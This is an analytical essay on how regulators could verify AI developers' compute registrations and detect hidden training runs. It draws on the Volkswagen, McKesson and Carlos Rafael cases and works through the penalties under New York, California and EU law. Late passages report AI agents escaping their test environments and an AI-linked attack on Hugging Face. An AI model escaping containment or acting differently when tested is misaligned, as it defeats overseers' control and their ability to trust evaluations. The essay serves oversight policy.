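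Baker does not assume that computation leaves the same traces as uranium, so his proposal relies on mechanisms built into AI chips that would create evidence of how a company used the chips. Inspectors would visit data centres mainly to check that the chips were present and that nobody had tampered with them. This would answer the objection about missing traces, but only if the mechanisms were secure, protected companies' secrets and did not cost too much. Baker lists developing these mechanisms as one of the two main preparations.

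By 2025, Baker no longer relied on chips alone. In a working paper, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, including security features in chips, network taps, power sensors, interviews and whistleblower programmes. An operator who defeated one could still be caught by another. But they warn that operators will probably be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The working paper is therefore more cautious than the 2023 paper about how soon an inspector could make up for the lack of physical traces.

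In 2023 Baker thought governments would tolerate less cost and intrusion in checks on AI than in checks on nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority. He expected this to change if the dangers of AI became more pressing.

Governments can also prepare by setting up a limited verification system early, with legal powers they can extend quickly. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Safeguards first covered research reactors and later all of a country's nuclear facilities, and American and Soviet inspectors checked medium-range missiles before long-range ones. New York's law may allow a similar expansion, because its AI office can require more information in the disclosure statement.

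Starting with a weak inspection system is risky if nobody strengthens it until it fails. The IAEA discovered Iraq's programme in 1991, but the Model Additional Protocol was not ready until 1997 and did not take effect in South Korea until 2004. An AI developer could train many generations of models in those 13 years.

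## Licensed companies that exceeded their licences

A national regulator usually has more power over a company than the International Atomic Energy Agency has over a country. A regulator can refuse to let a product go on sale, enter a building with a warrant and ask prosecutors to bring charges. Volkswagen, the drug distributor McKesson and the fishing magnate Carlos Rafael all held valid American approvals, and the government penalised each for conduct that had lasted about four years or longer.

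Each case has a counterpart at Larkfield. Volkswagen's cars met the emissions limit only during official tests. McKesson failed to report suspicious customers, and a compute provider might do the same. Rafael described fish he was not allowed to catch as fish he was allowed to catch, much as an operator might describe training as inference.

### Volkswagen

Carmakers need a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they can sell a new car in the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen, the application has to include the results of the company's own emissions tests, and describe and justify every part of the design, including software, that changes how the emission controls work. The EPA won't certify a car with a "defeat device", a design feature that weakens those controls in normal driving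 without an accepted reason, such as preventing damage to the car.

The emissions tests take place on rollers in a laboratory. The main test follows a published pattern of speeds for about half an hour, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018). A fixed pattern lets any laboratory repeat the test, but it also lets a car's software recognise the test.

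Volkswagen's engineers began designing a new diesel engine for the American market in 2006, but found that they could not meet a stricter limit on nitrogen oxides and still make a car that enough people would buy. So they wrote software that recognised the official test and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars could emit up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The company did not disclose the software when it applied to the EPA for certificates, and the EPA issued them.

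The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). The engineers fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five Californian routes, including highways, city streets and hills. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington state.

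The first car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit, and the second 5 to 20 times. The university later identified both as Volkswagens (WVU Today, 2015). The third car stayed at or below the limit except on the hilly rural route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

The laboratory results made the road results much more suspicious. At a California government laboratory, the first two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, about half and a little over a third of the limit. On the long highway drive, the second car averaged 0.26 grams, roughly 16 times its laboratory result. Engines usually emit more NOx when cold, and only the laboratory test included a cold start, so engine temperature could not explain the higher emissions on the road. The engineers had also checked all three cars for faults and found none.

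A shorter road test might have missed the problem, because the second car met the limit on flat stretches of highway with cruise control set to about 120 kilometres an hour.

The study did not prove cheating. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested, and the third car showed that emissions can be far too high on one kind of road without being high in general. The EPA also accepts that a company can create a defeat device through poor design, without meaning to deceive anyone.

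Volkswagen took advantage of this uncertainty. California's regulators, working with the EPA, ran their own tests and asked the company increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen's employees replied with data and presentations that blamed innocent technical problems. They also told regulators that a software update would improve durability and emissions, when it made the cars better at recognising a test.

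Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, after the agencies made clear they would not certify its 2016 diesel cars without a proper explanation. On 18 September the EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. A second notice in November covered cars with larger engines, and the total eventually reached about 590,000 cars, which Volkswagen had been selling since 2008.

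The university's project was cheap. In its slides on the project, the university's engine research centre puts the award at about $69,387, a little over a third of what the researchers had proposed, and says that "serendipity played a major role" (CAFEE, 2019). A regulator could easily have paid for such a test, but it would have needed a reason to do so.

The EPA told its inspector general that it had missed Volkswagen's fraud because diesels were a very small share of American cars, the company had hidden the software, and the agency had relied entirely on the standard tests. Outside experts agreed that there had been no clear warning sign.

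That is probably fair to the staff who reviewed the applications, but the EPA had known about the general risk for decades. The inspector general lists earlier cases, going back to 1973, that involved several carmakers, including one in which Volkswagen failed to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars. In 1998, after two such cases, the EPA told manufacturers to disclose and justify every device that altered the emission controls. This helped the agency review honest applications, but a company willing to lie could leave the device out.

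Volkswagen pleaded guilty on 10 March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. It paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and agreed to three years of probation under an independent monitor. Separate civil settlements with the government added $1.5 billion. Prosecutors also charged six Volkswagen executives and employees.

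The plea agreement explains how the two sides arrived at the fine. They began with a loss of $8.5 billion, a figure that already included a 50 per cent reduction because either side might have lost at trial. Federal guidelines multiplied this by between two and four, partly because senior managers were involved and employees had destroyed documents. That gave a minimum of $17.1 billion. Volkswagen then received a discount of about 20 per cent for cooperating and a credit for the $11 billion it had promised to car owners and a pollution fund:

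$17.1 billion × 0.8 − $11 billion ≈ $2.7 billion

This is close to the agreed fine, since the discount was approximate. Most of the money went on compensation and reducing pollution.

The EPA changed its testing almost immediately, announcing on 25 September 2015 that it would screen cars for defeat devices, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. It now varies the standard tests, uses new ones and measures some cars on the road. The inspector general credits these methods with finding defeat devices in cars from at least one other manufacturer. In January 2017 the EPA issued Fiat Chrysler a notice of violation over its diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks. Volkswagen had to start testing its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it.

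Before the scandal, a European Commission working group was already planning to add road tests to the approval process (ICCT, 2014). The EU began requiring them for new models in September 2017, and the scandal may have sped up the change.

An inspector at Larkfield could similarly compare power readings on days with announced visits to those on other days. If the declared work stayed the same but the readings changed whenever inspectors arrived, Larkfield would have to explain why. As with the cars, the inspector could not determine the cause from the difference alone.

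### McKesson

McKesson is one of the largest drug distributors in the United States. Its warehouses need registrations from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to handle controlled drugs, including the opioid painkillers oxycodone and hydrocodone. A registered distributor does not break the rules merely by selling large quantities of these drugs to pharmacies.

The law instead requires the distributor to watch for suspicious orders and report them to the DEA. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Compliance Addendum* lists three types: orders of unusual size, orders of unusual frequency, and orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern. A distributor must also keep effective controls against diversion, the loss of drugs to illegal users and sellers.

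In 2008 McKesson paid a $13.25 million civil penalty for failing to report suspicious orders, and set up a programme to monitor them. The government later alleged that the company had not properly followed the programme. Between June 2008 and May 2013, McKesson processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado and reported 16 as suspicious. All 16 related to one incident involving a customer it had recently dropped, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *McKesson Agrees to Pay Record $150 Million Settlement*.

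McKesson's conduct involved less active deception than Volkswagen's. The government did not accuse McKesson of running a secret warehouse or inventing customers, and McKesson's own records contained the orders. Still, the missing reports made its business look more normal to the DEA than it was.

The DEA inspected McKesson's warehouse in Aurora, Colorado, under a warrant on 12 March 2013. It later used a second warrant, numerous subpoenas and regular inspections to examine other warehouses, according to a settlement document from the U.S. Department of Justice. In a lawsuit, the Ohio Attorney General (2018) listed twelve McKesson warehouses, from Massachusetts to California, where controls had failed.

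Distributors must also regularly report their sales of oxycodone, hydrocodone and many other controlled drugs to a DEA database called ARCOS. These reports are separate from the warnings about suspicious orders, so the DEA still received sales figures when a distributor sent no warnings.

The database could also reveal a pharmacy's total purchases, which no single distributor could see. If a small-town pharmacy buys 20,000 pills a month from each of four distributors, each distributor sees only its own order, but the DEA can add up all 80,000 pills and compare the total with the town's population. A high total might have a good explanation, such as a nearby cancer hospital, but the DEA could find that out by asking.

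The settlement announcement doesn't explain whether ARCOS led the DEA to McKesson, but the agency had relevant data during the five years when McKesson reported almost nothing from Colorado. Collecting data wasn't enough, because somebody also had to look for unusual buyers and for distributors that reported suspiciously few of them.

In January 2017 McKesson agreed to pay $150 million, about 11 times its 2008 penalty. It also agreed to stop selling controlled drugs from warehouses in Colorado, Ohio, Michigan and Florida for several years, on a staggered schedule. This was the first civil settlement under the same drug law to require an independent monitor to check compliance. McKesson settled without a trial, so no court decided whether the government's claims were true.

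The suspensions were narrow. In Florida, the order affected one warehouse and one drug, hydromorphone, according to the Florida Department of Health's *DEA’s suspension of McKesson Corporation Retraction* (2017), which corrected an earlier notice that had confused people about the order's scope. Suspending a large distributor completely could leave hospitals and legitimate patients short of medicine, so a regulator has good reason to limit the order, even though this makes the punishment less severe.

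In 2018 Congress required the DEA to set up a central database of suspicious orders and to show distributors how much other companies were selling to the same pharmacy. In 2022 McKesson and two other large distributors reached a settlement with states and local governments that went further. It provided for a shared system to combine the distributors' data and for checks on which doctors prescribed the most of the drugs that people often misuse.

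The closest parallel in AI is a compute provider that has to report suspicious customers. If a provider such as Larkfield set its own limits for what counted as a suspicious job, it could raise them whenever a valued customer came close. A regulator should set the limits itself, or at least require Larkfield to record and justify each change. The regulator should also compare how many reports different providers file. An inspector should check any provider that has thousands of customers but has filed no reports, even though its customers may have done nothing suspicious.

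### Carlos Rafael

Carlos Rafael owned 32 fishing vessels and 44 permits through shell companies in New Bedford, Massachusetts, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts (*Owner of One of the Nation's Largest Commercial Fishing Businesses Sentenced*). His permits allowed the boats to fish, but federal quotas limited their catch of each species. The quotas were strict for cod and sole but much more generous for haddock.

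From 2012 to January 2016, Rafael misreported the species of about 782,812 pounds (355 tonnes) of fish to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). He reported cod, sole and other species with strict quotas as haddock or another plentiful species. He sold much of this fish to a New York wholesaler for bags of cash.

Captains and fish dealers file separate reports, which should make a false catch report easier to find. But Rafael owned both the boats and a dealer, Carlos Seafood, so the two reports could match even if both were false. An inspector would face the same difficulty if Larkfield trained a model on its own chips, since there would be no outside provider's bills to compare with Larkfield's records.

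Checking the total weight would not necessarily have helped either, because a tonne of cod weighs as much as a tonne of haddock. Somebody had to look at the fish to tell them apart. Similarly, an accelerator-hour of training takes up as much of Larkfield's capacity as an accelerator-hour of inference.

Federal agents exposed the scheme by posing as organised criminals who wanted to buy Carlos Seafood. Rafael told them about the New York buyer and said he had received $668,000 in cash in their most recent dealings. A seller has reason to reveal hidden income because it makes the business look more valuable. Tax investigators, the Coast Guard and NOAA enforcement officers also worked on the investigation.

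The authorities arrested Rafael in February 2016, and he pleaded guilty in March 2017. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Owner of One of the Largest Commercial Fishing Businesses in U.S. Pleads* lists 23 counts of false labelling and misidentifying fish among the charges. The other charges included falsifying federal records, cash smuggling and tax evasion. In September 2017 a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release during which he could not work in fishing. He also had to pay a $200,000 fine and $108,929 in restitution to the Treasury.

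Prosecutors wanted Rafael to forfeit 13 vessels and their permits for groundfish (species such as cod and haddock that live near the seabed). The judge had the "gravest concerns" about whether taking all 13 would be constitutional, according to Bangor Daily News (2017). In October 2017 he ordered Rafael to forfeit four boats and 34 permits, according to WBUR's *Fishing Magnate 'The Codfather' Must Forfeit 4 Boats, 34 Permits* (2017). A boat can hold several permits, one for each fishery. In a later civil settlement, Rafael agreed to leave the industry permanently and sold his 11 scallop boats.

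Losing his permits probably threatened Rafael more than the fine, which was less than a third of the cash he said he had received from the New York buyer in their latest dealings. Without boats or permits, he could not use the rest of his money to start again.

Prosecutors said his false reports let him keep fishing while honest competitors had to stop. Scientists use catch reports to estimate how many fish remain, so reporting cod as haddock could also make the estimates for both species less accurate.

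Many of Rafael's boats belonged to a "sector", a group that shares a quota and must report its members' catches. In November 2017 NOAA withdrew the sector's permission to catch groundfish. This put pressure on the group to control its members, but it also left crews without work even though prosecutors had not accused them of anything. The New England Fishery Management Council (2017) had put the case on its agenda soon after the sentence.

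In 2022 NOAA approved rules that aim to put a human observer or a camera system on every groundfish trip by a sector boat, as long as federal funding is available. These would address Rafael's method directly, because somebody other than the owner could identify the fish. His case was not the only reason for the rules, since concern about unreported catches was wider.

A crew can still obstruct inspectors who have boarded its boat. The captain of one of Rafael's boats pleaded guilty in 2018 to interfering with a Coast Guard inspection, and received two years of probation and a $15,000 fine. *New Bedford Fishing Boat Captain Sentenced for Interfering with Coast Guard Inspection*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, describes his offence as destroying or removing property.

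### How the cases came to light

| | Volkswagen | McKesson | Carlos Rafael |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval held | EPA certificates for groups of cars | DEA registrations for warehouses | Federal fishing permits |
| Excess | NOx up to 40 times the limit on the road | Alleged supply of suspicious orders without reporting them | 782,812 pounds of fish reported as the wrong species |
| Concealment | Undisclosed software; misleading answers | Only 16 of more than 1.6 million Colorado orders reported as suspicious | False reports by boats and dealer |
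| Discovery | University road tests, then government tests | Inspection warrant, subpoenas and company records; the DEA also held sales data | Undercover agents |
| Duration | Sales from 2008 to 2015; planning from 2006 | 2008 to 2013 | 2012 to January 2016 |
| Main sanction | $2.8 billion criminal fine; $1.5 billion in civil settlements | $150 million; partial suspensions | 46 months in prison; loss of four boats and 34 permits |
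| Later change | Varied tests and road tests | Shared sales data and a central database of suspicious orders | Target of monitoring every sector groundfish trip |

In each of these cases, the company supplied the information on which the regulator normally relied, and no account describes an official finding the problem by reading an application or renewal form. The breakthrough in the Volkswagen case came from a measurement taken in conditions that the company's software did not recognise as a test, and in Rafael's case from a conversation that he did not know was with the government.

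McKesson's case is closer to ordinary supervision. The DEA used inspection powers that came with the registration, and the company's own records showed how few orders it had reported. The agency also knew where to look because of the earlier settlement. Regulators should keep using inspections rather than rely on outsiders, despite the Volkswagen and Rafael cases.

Regulators' routine powers mattered even when outsiders made the first discovery. The university had tested only three cars, so it could not show how many others had the same software, and it had no power to refuse Volkswagen a certificate. California's laboratory followed up the results, and both the California and federal agencies could withhold permission to sell new models, which gave Volkswagen a reason to answer them.

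False paperwork also helped prosecutors, who could charge Volkswagen with importing cars under false statements and Rafael with falsifying federal records. If neither had been required to report anything, prosecutors would have had fewer false statements to charge. This is a good reason to require detailed AI registrations even if inspectors rarely catch anyone by reading them.

The type of evidence that worked also depended on the violation. A road test can reveal excess pollution years after a car was built, as long as the car still runs. Investigators couldn't test Rafael's cod after a restaurant had served it, so they needed his admissions and records. Hidden AI training is more like the cod case, so an inspector without power readings from the time of the training may learn more from a manager who is willing to talk than from better laboratory tests.

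### The violations nobody found

Three known cases can't tell us how often licensed companies exceed their licences. The number of known cases depends on both the number of violations and the chance of discovering each one:

known cases ≈ violations × chance of discovery

Three discoveries could mean that there were three violations and investigators found them all, or that there were 300 and each had a 1 per cent chance of discovery. We cannot tell which from the three case files, because a company that successfully hid its violation would have no case file.

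The same problem affects comparisons of discovery methods. Famous cases tend to be large and long-running, which usually means that routine checks had already failed. Suppose 100 companies exceeded their licences. Routine inspections caught 60 within a few months and ended with small fines, outsiders exposed three after several years, and 37 were never caught. Newspapers would mostly cover the three. Their readers might conclude that routine inspections were useless, although inspectors had caught 20 times as many companies as outsiders.

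We also can't assume that these schemes lasted a typical length of time. Violations that inspectors stop within weeks rarely become well known, so the famous cases tend to be the longer ones. But the most successful schemes may still be running, and we can't yet measure how long those will last.

A regulator could get a better estimate by inspecting companies at random, because the estimate would not depend on tips or suspicion. But the inspections must also be able to find the violation. The EPA chose some cars at random for testing before 2015. It could have given every Volkswagen diesel the standard test and still found nothing wrong, because the cars' software would have detected the test.

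Suppose an AI regulator inspected 100 registered sites at random, using a method that detected hidden training half of the time, and found none. If *r* is the share of sites with hidden training, the chance of finding nothing would be:

(1 − 0.5*r*)^100

The chance that the inspections find nothing falls to 5 per cent when *r*, the share of sites hiding training, is about 6 per cent. The regulator could therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 6 per cent of sites were hiding training, but it could not claim that none were. With only 20 inspections, the limit rises to about 28 per cent. Few sites are large enough to train the most advanced models, so even a regulator that inspected all of them might be left with a wide range of possible values for *r*.

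## Choosing a response when the evidence does not match the registration

Suppose Larkfield's 90-day account leaves 9 million accelerator-hours unexplained, more than the 7.9 million the inspector would attribute to measurement error. The company may have hidden a training run, misjudged the efficiency of its own inference or forgotten to report a change. The inspector has to find out which before choosing among a correction, a penalty, a suspension and a referral to prosecutors.

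### From mismatch to decision

The inspector should take five steps, in this order:

1. Preserve the evidence.
2. Rule out measurement error.
3. Ask the company for an explanation.
4. Test the explanation against evidence the company does not control.
5. Choose a response.

Preserving evidence comes first because any question alerts the company that somebody has noticed. American companies may already have a duty to keep records at this stage, since that duty can begin once a company reasonably expects an investigation, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. A written notice would set a date after which Larkfield could not claim that it deleted logs without knowing they mattered. The inspector should also keep the raw meter readings and calibration records, because Larkfield may challenge them.

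Next, the inspector should look for mistakes on the regulator's side. A wrong figure for chip speed or a different rule for counting synthetic data could explain a gap of this size. A colleague who did not do the original calculation should repeat it from the raw records.

The request for an explanation should be in writing and have a deadline. Each European request to a model provider must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The inspector can ask what was running in one hall in March before mentioning that hall's power readings, which gives the company less chance to fit its answer to the evidence.

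An honest company may not know the answer. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Larkfield could reasonably ask for another week to search its logs, but it could not reasonably keep changing its explanation for more than a year, as Volkswagen did with its regulators.

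Suppose Larkfield says it spent the missing hours testing a model before release. If that is true, there should be dated test results and engineers who remember the work, and rerunning a few of the tests on a trusted machine should take about as long as Larkfield claims. The inspector should write down what evidence to expect before looking for it. Otherwise it is easy to accept a weak explanation, or to keep demanding more from a company that has given a good one.

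The order can change in an emergency. If the hidden run might produce a dangerous model within days, a regulator with the power to pause the run should do that first and argue about the accounts afterwards.

### How much proof each response needs

A regulator needs little evidence to ask a question but much more to impose a penalty. In an American civil case, the government usually has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, while in a criminal case it has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

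An accounting mismatch may not meet even the civil standard. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of 10,000 registered sites each hide a run as large as Larkfield's declared one. The accounting test would flag about 28 per cent of the dishonest sites, or 140, and 2 per cent of the 9,500 honest ones, or 190. The chance that a flagged site is hiding training would be:

140 ÷ (140 + 190) ≈ 42 per cent

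That would justify a visit but not a fine. If the inspector then finds checkpoints from a model that Larkfield never declared, and such a find is 20 times as likely at a dishonest site as at an honest one, the chance that Larkfield is dishonest rises to about 94 per cent. A civil court might well accept that and a criminal court might not, though courts don't set the standard of proof as a percentage.

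The starting figure of 500 sites is a guess, and a lower one would weaken the case considerably. Even proof that Larkfield trained a second model would not show that it had a duty to report the model, or that whoever signed the registration knew about it.

### Late updates, careless errors and lies

In the case of a late update, the entry was true when the company filed it but later became outdated. Say Larkfield registered 20,000 accelerators in January, installed 600 more in March and had still not told the regulator in June. Delivery notes and installation records would show whether the new chips arrived after the filing. The innocent explanation is more convincing if Larkfield listed the new chips in its accounts and insurance, and if it had updated earlier entries without a reminder.

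An error is negligent if reasonable care would have prevented it. For example, Larkfield's staff might have copied the chip count from a year-old spreadsheet. To show negligence, the inspector has to establish what a careful company would have done, such as comparing the register with purchase records or following up when an engineer questioned the figure. A mix of overstatements and understatements suggests carelessness, but if every error made the company's training look smaller, the inspector should keep investigating whether they were deliberate.

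To show that a company knowingly made a false statement, the inspector needs evidence of what somebody there knew at the time. The best evidence would be a draft with the correct figure crossed out, an instruction to relabel training jobs as inference, or testimony from the person who received that instruction. Deleting logs after a preservation notice also counts against the company, although failing to switch off an automatic clean-up would be negligent rather than dishonest. Motive proves very little, since almost any developer could gain from reporting less training.

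It also matters who knew the figures were false. Larkfield's compliance officer might have signed the form in good faith, using figures that a research director had falsified. South Korea's government gave a similar account of its laser experiments. The inspector should therefore trace each number to the person who supplied it. An officer who suspected the truth and chose not to ask is more to blame than one who had no reason to doubt the figures.

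The laws require different degrees of fault. New York's RAISE Act, according to the text published by the New York State Senate, excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement would not be excused. The act's section on registration has no such exception, so the state's AI office apparently needs to prove only that the information was false. The European Commission can fine a model provider only if it finds that the breach was intentional or negligent.

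Referral for prosecution makes sense only when the registrant has lied. Under New York's ordinary criminal law, it is an offence to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains false information, and a more serious offence to do so with intent to defraud the state.

### What the AI laws can penalise

| Conduct | New York | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to register or notify | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid charges | No registration required | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
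| False facts in a registration or notice | $1,000 a day | No registration required | Same maximum |
| False statements about safety | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Up to $1 million per violation | Same maximum for misleading replies to the Commission |
| Hidden training | No specific penalty; the $1 million and $3 million limits apply if it broke the developer's safety framework | No specific penalty; up to $1 million if it broke the framework | Same maximum if the provider had a duty to notify |

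The million-dollar penalties in New York apply only to large developers, and the attorney general must sue to collect them. The AI office can impose the daily penalty itself, after giving notice and holding a hearing. National Law Review describes the two as separate provisions.

The $1,000 daily penalty is tiny for a company of this size. At the assumed price of $2 an accelerator-hour, Larkfield's cluster would earn that much in 90 seconds. Leaving a false list of owners uncorrected for a year would cost at most $365,000. The section published by the New York State Senate sets a penalty for each day the company "fails to correct false information", but doesn't specify whether the count starts when the company files or when somebody points out the error. If it starts with the notice, a company could lie for two years, correct the entry on the day it is notified and pay almost nothing.

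New York's attorney general could seek the Act's larger penalties for a false disclosure statement. Those penalties also cover failure to "transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires, and a false statement is arguably not compliant. A developer would answer that companies "file" the statement rather than "transmit" it, and that the legislature gave it its own penalty. But the Act adds that daily penalty to any others, which supports the attorney general. No court can have decided the point, because the Act is not yet in force.

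According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the act's maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones until an amendment lowered them, bringing them closer to California's.

Illinois also caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, but no court has yet decided how the cap would apply to a false disclosure statement.

None of the three American laws directly penalises the mismatch at Larkfield, because none of them requires companies to report the figures that don't match. European law comes closer to doing so, because a model provider can face the full fine for a misleading answer about its training compute. If officials doubt a provider's account, they should ask for the compute figure in writing, so that the provider has to either explain the mismatch or put a false figure on record.

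In extreme cases, the European Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These powers are less suited to a model that only a company's own engineers use, because it is not on the market. The RAISE Act contains no power to suspend a developer.

### Enforcement to date

News searches to early December 2026 found no penalty under any of these laws for a false registration or hidden training.

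The European Commission has mainly asked questions. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before then as very cooperative.

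Some of the requests concerned model security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Mondaq reports that others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The requests to those companies are the closest thing so far to enforcement over missing training paperwork, though they concern the data used to train the models rather than the amount of computing.

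On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. It already had incident reports from the companies but wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. According to ECO, Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when they try to establish whether a declaration is complete.

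In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information". The legal basis for proceedings may be contested, since the AI Act has exemptions for research and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

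California has gone further, but under older laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and sued the company in November. The suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta's office says OpenAI did not answer its detailed questions about such attacks, the Los Angeles Times reports. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified.

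Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press. If he wins, those orders could matter far more than a $1 million penalty. General laws like these may also be the best way to pursue a company that hides training, provided the state can show that the company deceived or endangered the public.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a new AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. The unit will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act and help with technical questions in other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It was still recruiting lawyers ten days later, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).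 In September, the office had asked AI workers to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. A tip from an engineer could give the unit evidence that is missing from disclosure statements.

### Whether the penalties would deter

Suppose hiding a training run is worth $100 million to a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, and the chance of detection and punishment is 50 per cent. New York's maximum for a repeat violation then has an expected cost of:

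0.5 × $3 million = $1.5 million

For the European maximum it is:

0.5 × 3% × $10 billion = $150 million

| | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty | $1.5 million | $150 million |
| Average result if the developer always keeps the gain | $98.5 million profit | $50 million loss |
| Average result if it loses the gain when caught | $48.5 million profit | $100 million loss |

If this developer kept the gain, New York's penalty would not deter it even if detection were certain, and neither would the $30 million maximum that the state abandoned. The European fine would deter it if the chance of detection were above one third, or above one quarter if the developer also lost the gain.

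It is hard to take away what a company gains from undeclared training. A court can order the company to delete the model or hand over the profits, but its engineers will remember what they learned from training it.

The European figure is also a ceiling. The actual fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and a fine of 1 per cent of turnover would have an expected cost of only $50 million. For a smaller developer with a turnover of $1 billion, a 3 per cent fine would be $30 million and its expected cost $15 million, well short of the gain. New York's total could rise if a court found several violations, but at a 50 per cent chance of detection it would take 67 repeat violations, each penalised at the maximum, to outweigh the gain.

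The calculation leaves out lost customers, legal fees, private lawsuits under other laws and any court order that slows the company's work. It also treats the company as a single decision-maker. A manager may care more about a small risk of prosecution than about a large fine that shareholders would pay, or may risk the fine because it would come five years after the bonus. The calculation also compares the penalty only with the company's gain. If the hidden run put the public at risk of harm valued at far more than $100 million, a fine that only cancelled the gain would be too low.

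Higher penalties make inspectors' mistakes more harmful. If a misread meter could lead to a $300 million fine, honest companies would spend heavily on lawyers and might refuse to answer informal questions.

### Choosing a sanction

A correction with a short deadline is usually enough for a first late update. A careless error deserves a penalty if the company ignored warnings, along with more frequent reporting until its records improve. A lie justifies the largest penalty available and a referral to prosecutors.

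Suspension is the only one of these measures that stops the activity at once. It also harms customers who have done nothing wrong, just as suspending Carlos Rafael's fishing group harmed the crews of other boats. A regulator can reduce the harm by suspending only the training run instead of the whole site. If hidden training occupied 2,600 of Larkfield's accelerators, stopping those would cost about $125,000 a day in lost rental income, compared with $960,000 for the whole cluster. The inspector would have to keep watching, since Larkfield could otherwise restart the run on other chips. The order should also require Larkfield to keep the checkpoints as evidence.

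A fine doesn't affect lawful users and is easy to adjust to the seriousness of the breach, but a company that expects to pay it may treat it as a cost of training. After its 2008 penalty, McKesson faced much larger claims over the same kind of failure. A second fine should therefore be much higher than the first and come with conditions the company can't meet by paying, such as outside checks on its job logs.

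Leniency for companies that report themselves is attractive in AI because the company may be the only source of evidence about who ordered the training and where the copies of the model are. A company with a 50 per cent chance of being caught and fined $300 million faces an expected loss of $150 million, so a certain fine of $120 million might persuade it to come forward. If the penalty is only $3 million, leniency offers very little, because confessing could cost the company a model worth $100 million.

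Too generous a discount would encourage companies to finish the training and then confess. If the reduced fine were $90 million and the company kept its $100 million gain, it would still be $10 million better off. The regulator should require the company to give up the model as a condition of leniency. It should also reduce the discount each month and end it once an inspector has asked about the discrepancy. A company that discovers an employee's unauthorised run should get more credit than one whose directors approved the training.

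An outside monitor suits a company that has broken its promises before, or one whose records are too poor to trust. Volkswagen and McKesson both had to accept one. A monitor at Larkfield could compare the job logs with the declared runs every month, which an ordinary inspector would not have time to do. The order should explicitly grant the monitor the access it would need to scheduling software, power readings and staff. The regulator should choose the monitor and Larkfield should pay, because factory auditors in Gujarat were lenient when the factories hired them. Monitoring is slow and expensive, and seems excessive for a single late entry.

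### When the rules on counting compute are unclear

Suppose Larkfield reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an inspector calculates 1.1 × 10^25, which is 37.5 per cent higher and above the European threshold. The whole difference might come from generating reusable synthetic data, which the European Commission generally counts but Erben and colleagues would leave out.

If Larkfield wrote down its method before the run, used the same method for other models and gave the inspector the calculations, the sensible response is to correct the figure and require the notice. A large fine would punish a reasonable reading of a difficult rule. It would also encourage other developers to keep fewer written calculations, making later inspections harder. The case for a penalty is much stronger if Larkfield changed its method shortly before filing, or gave investors a higher total for the same model.

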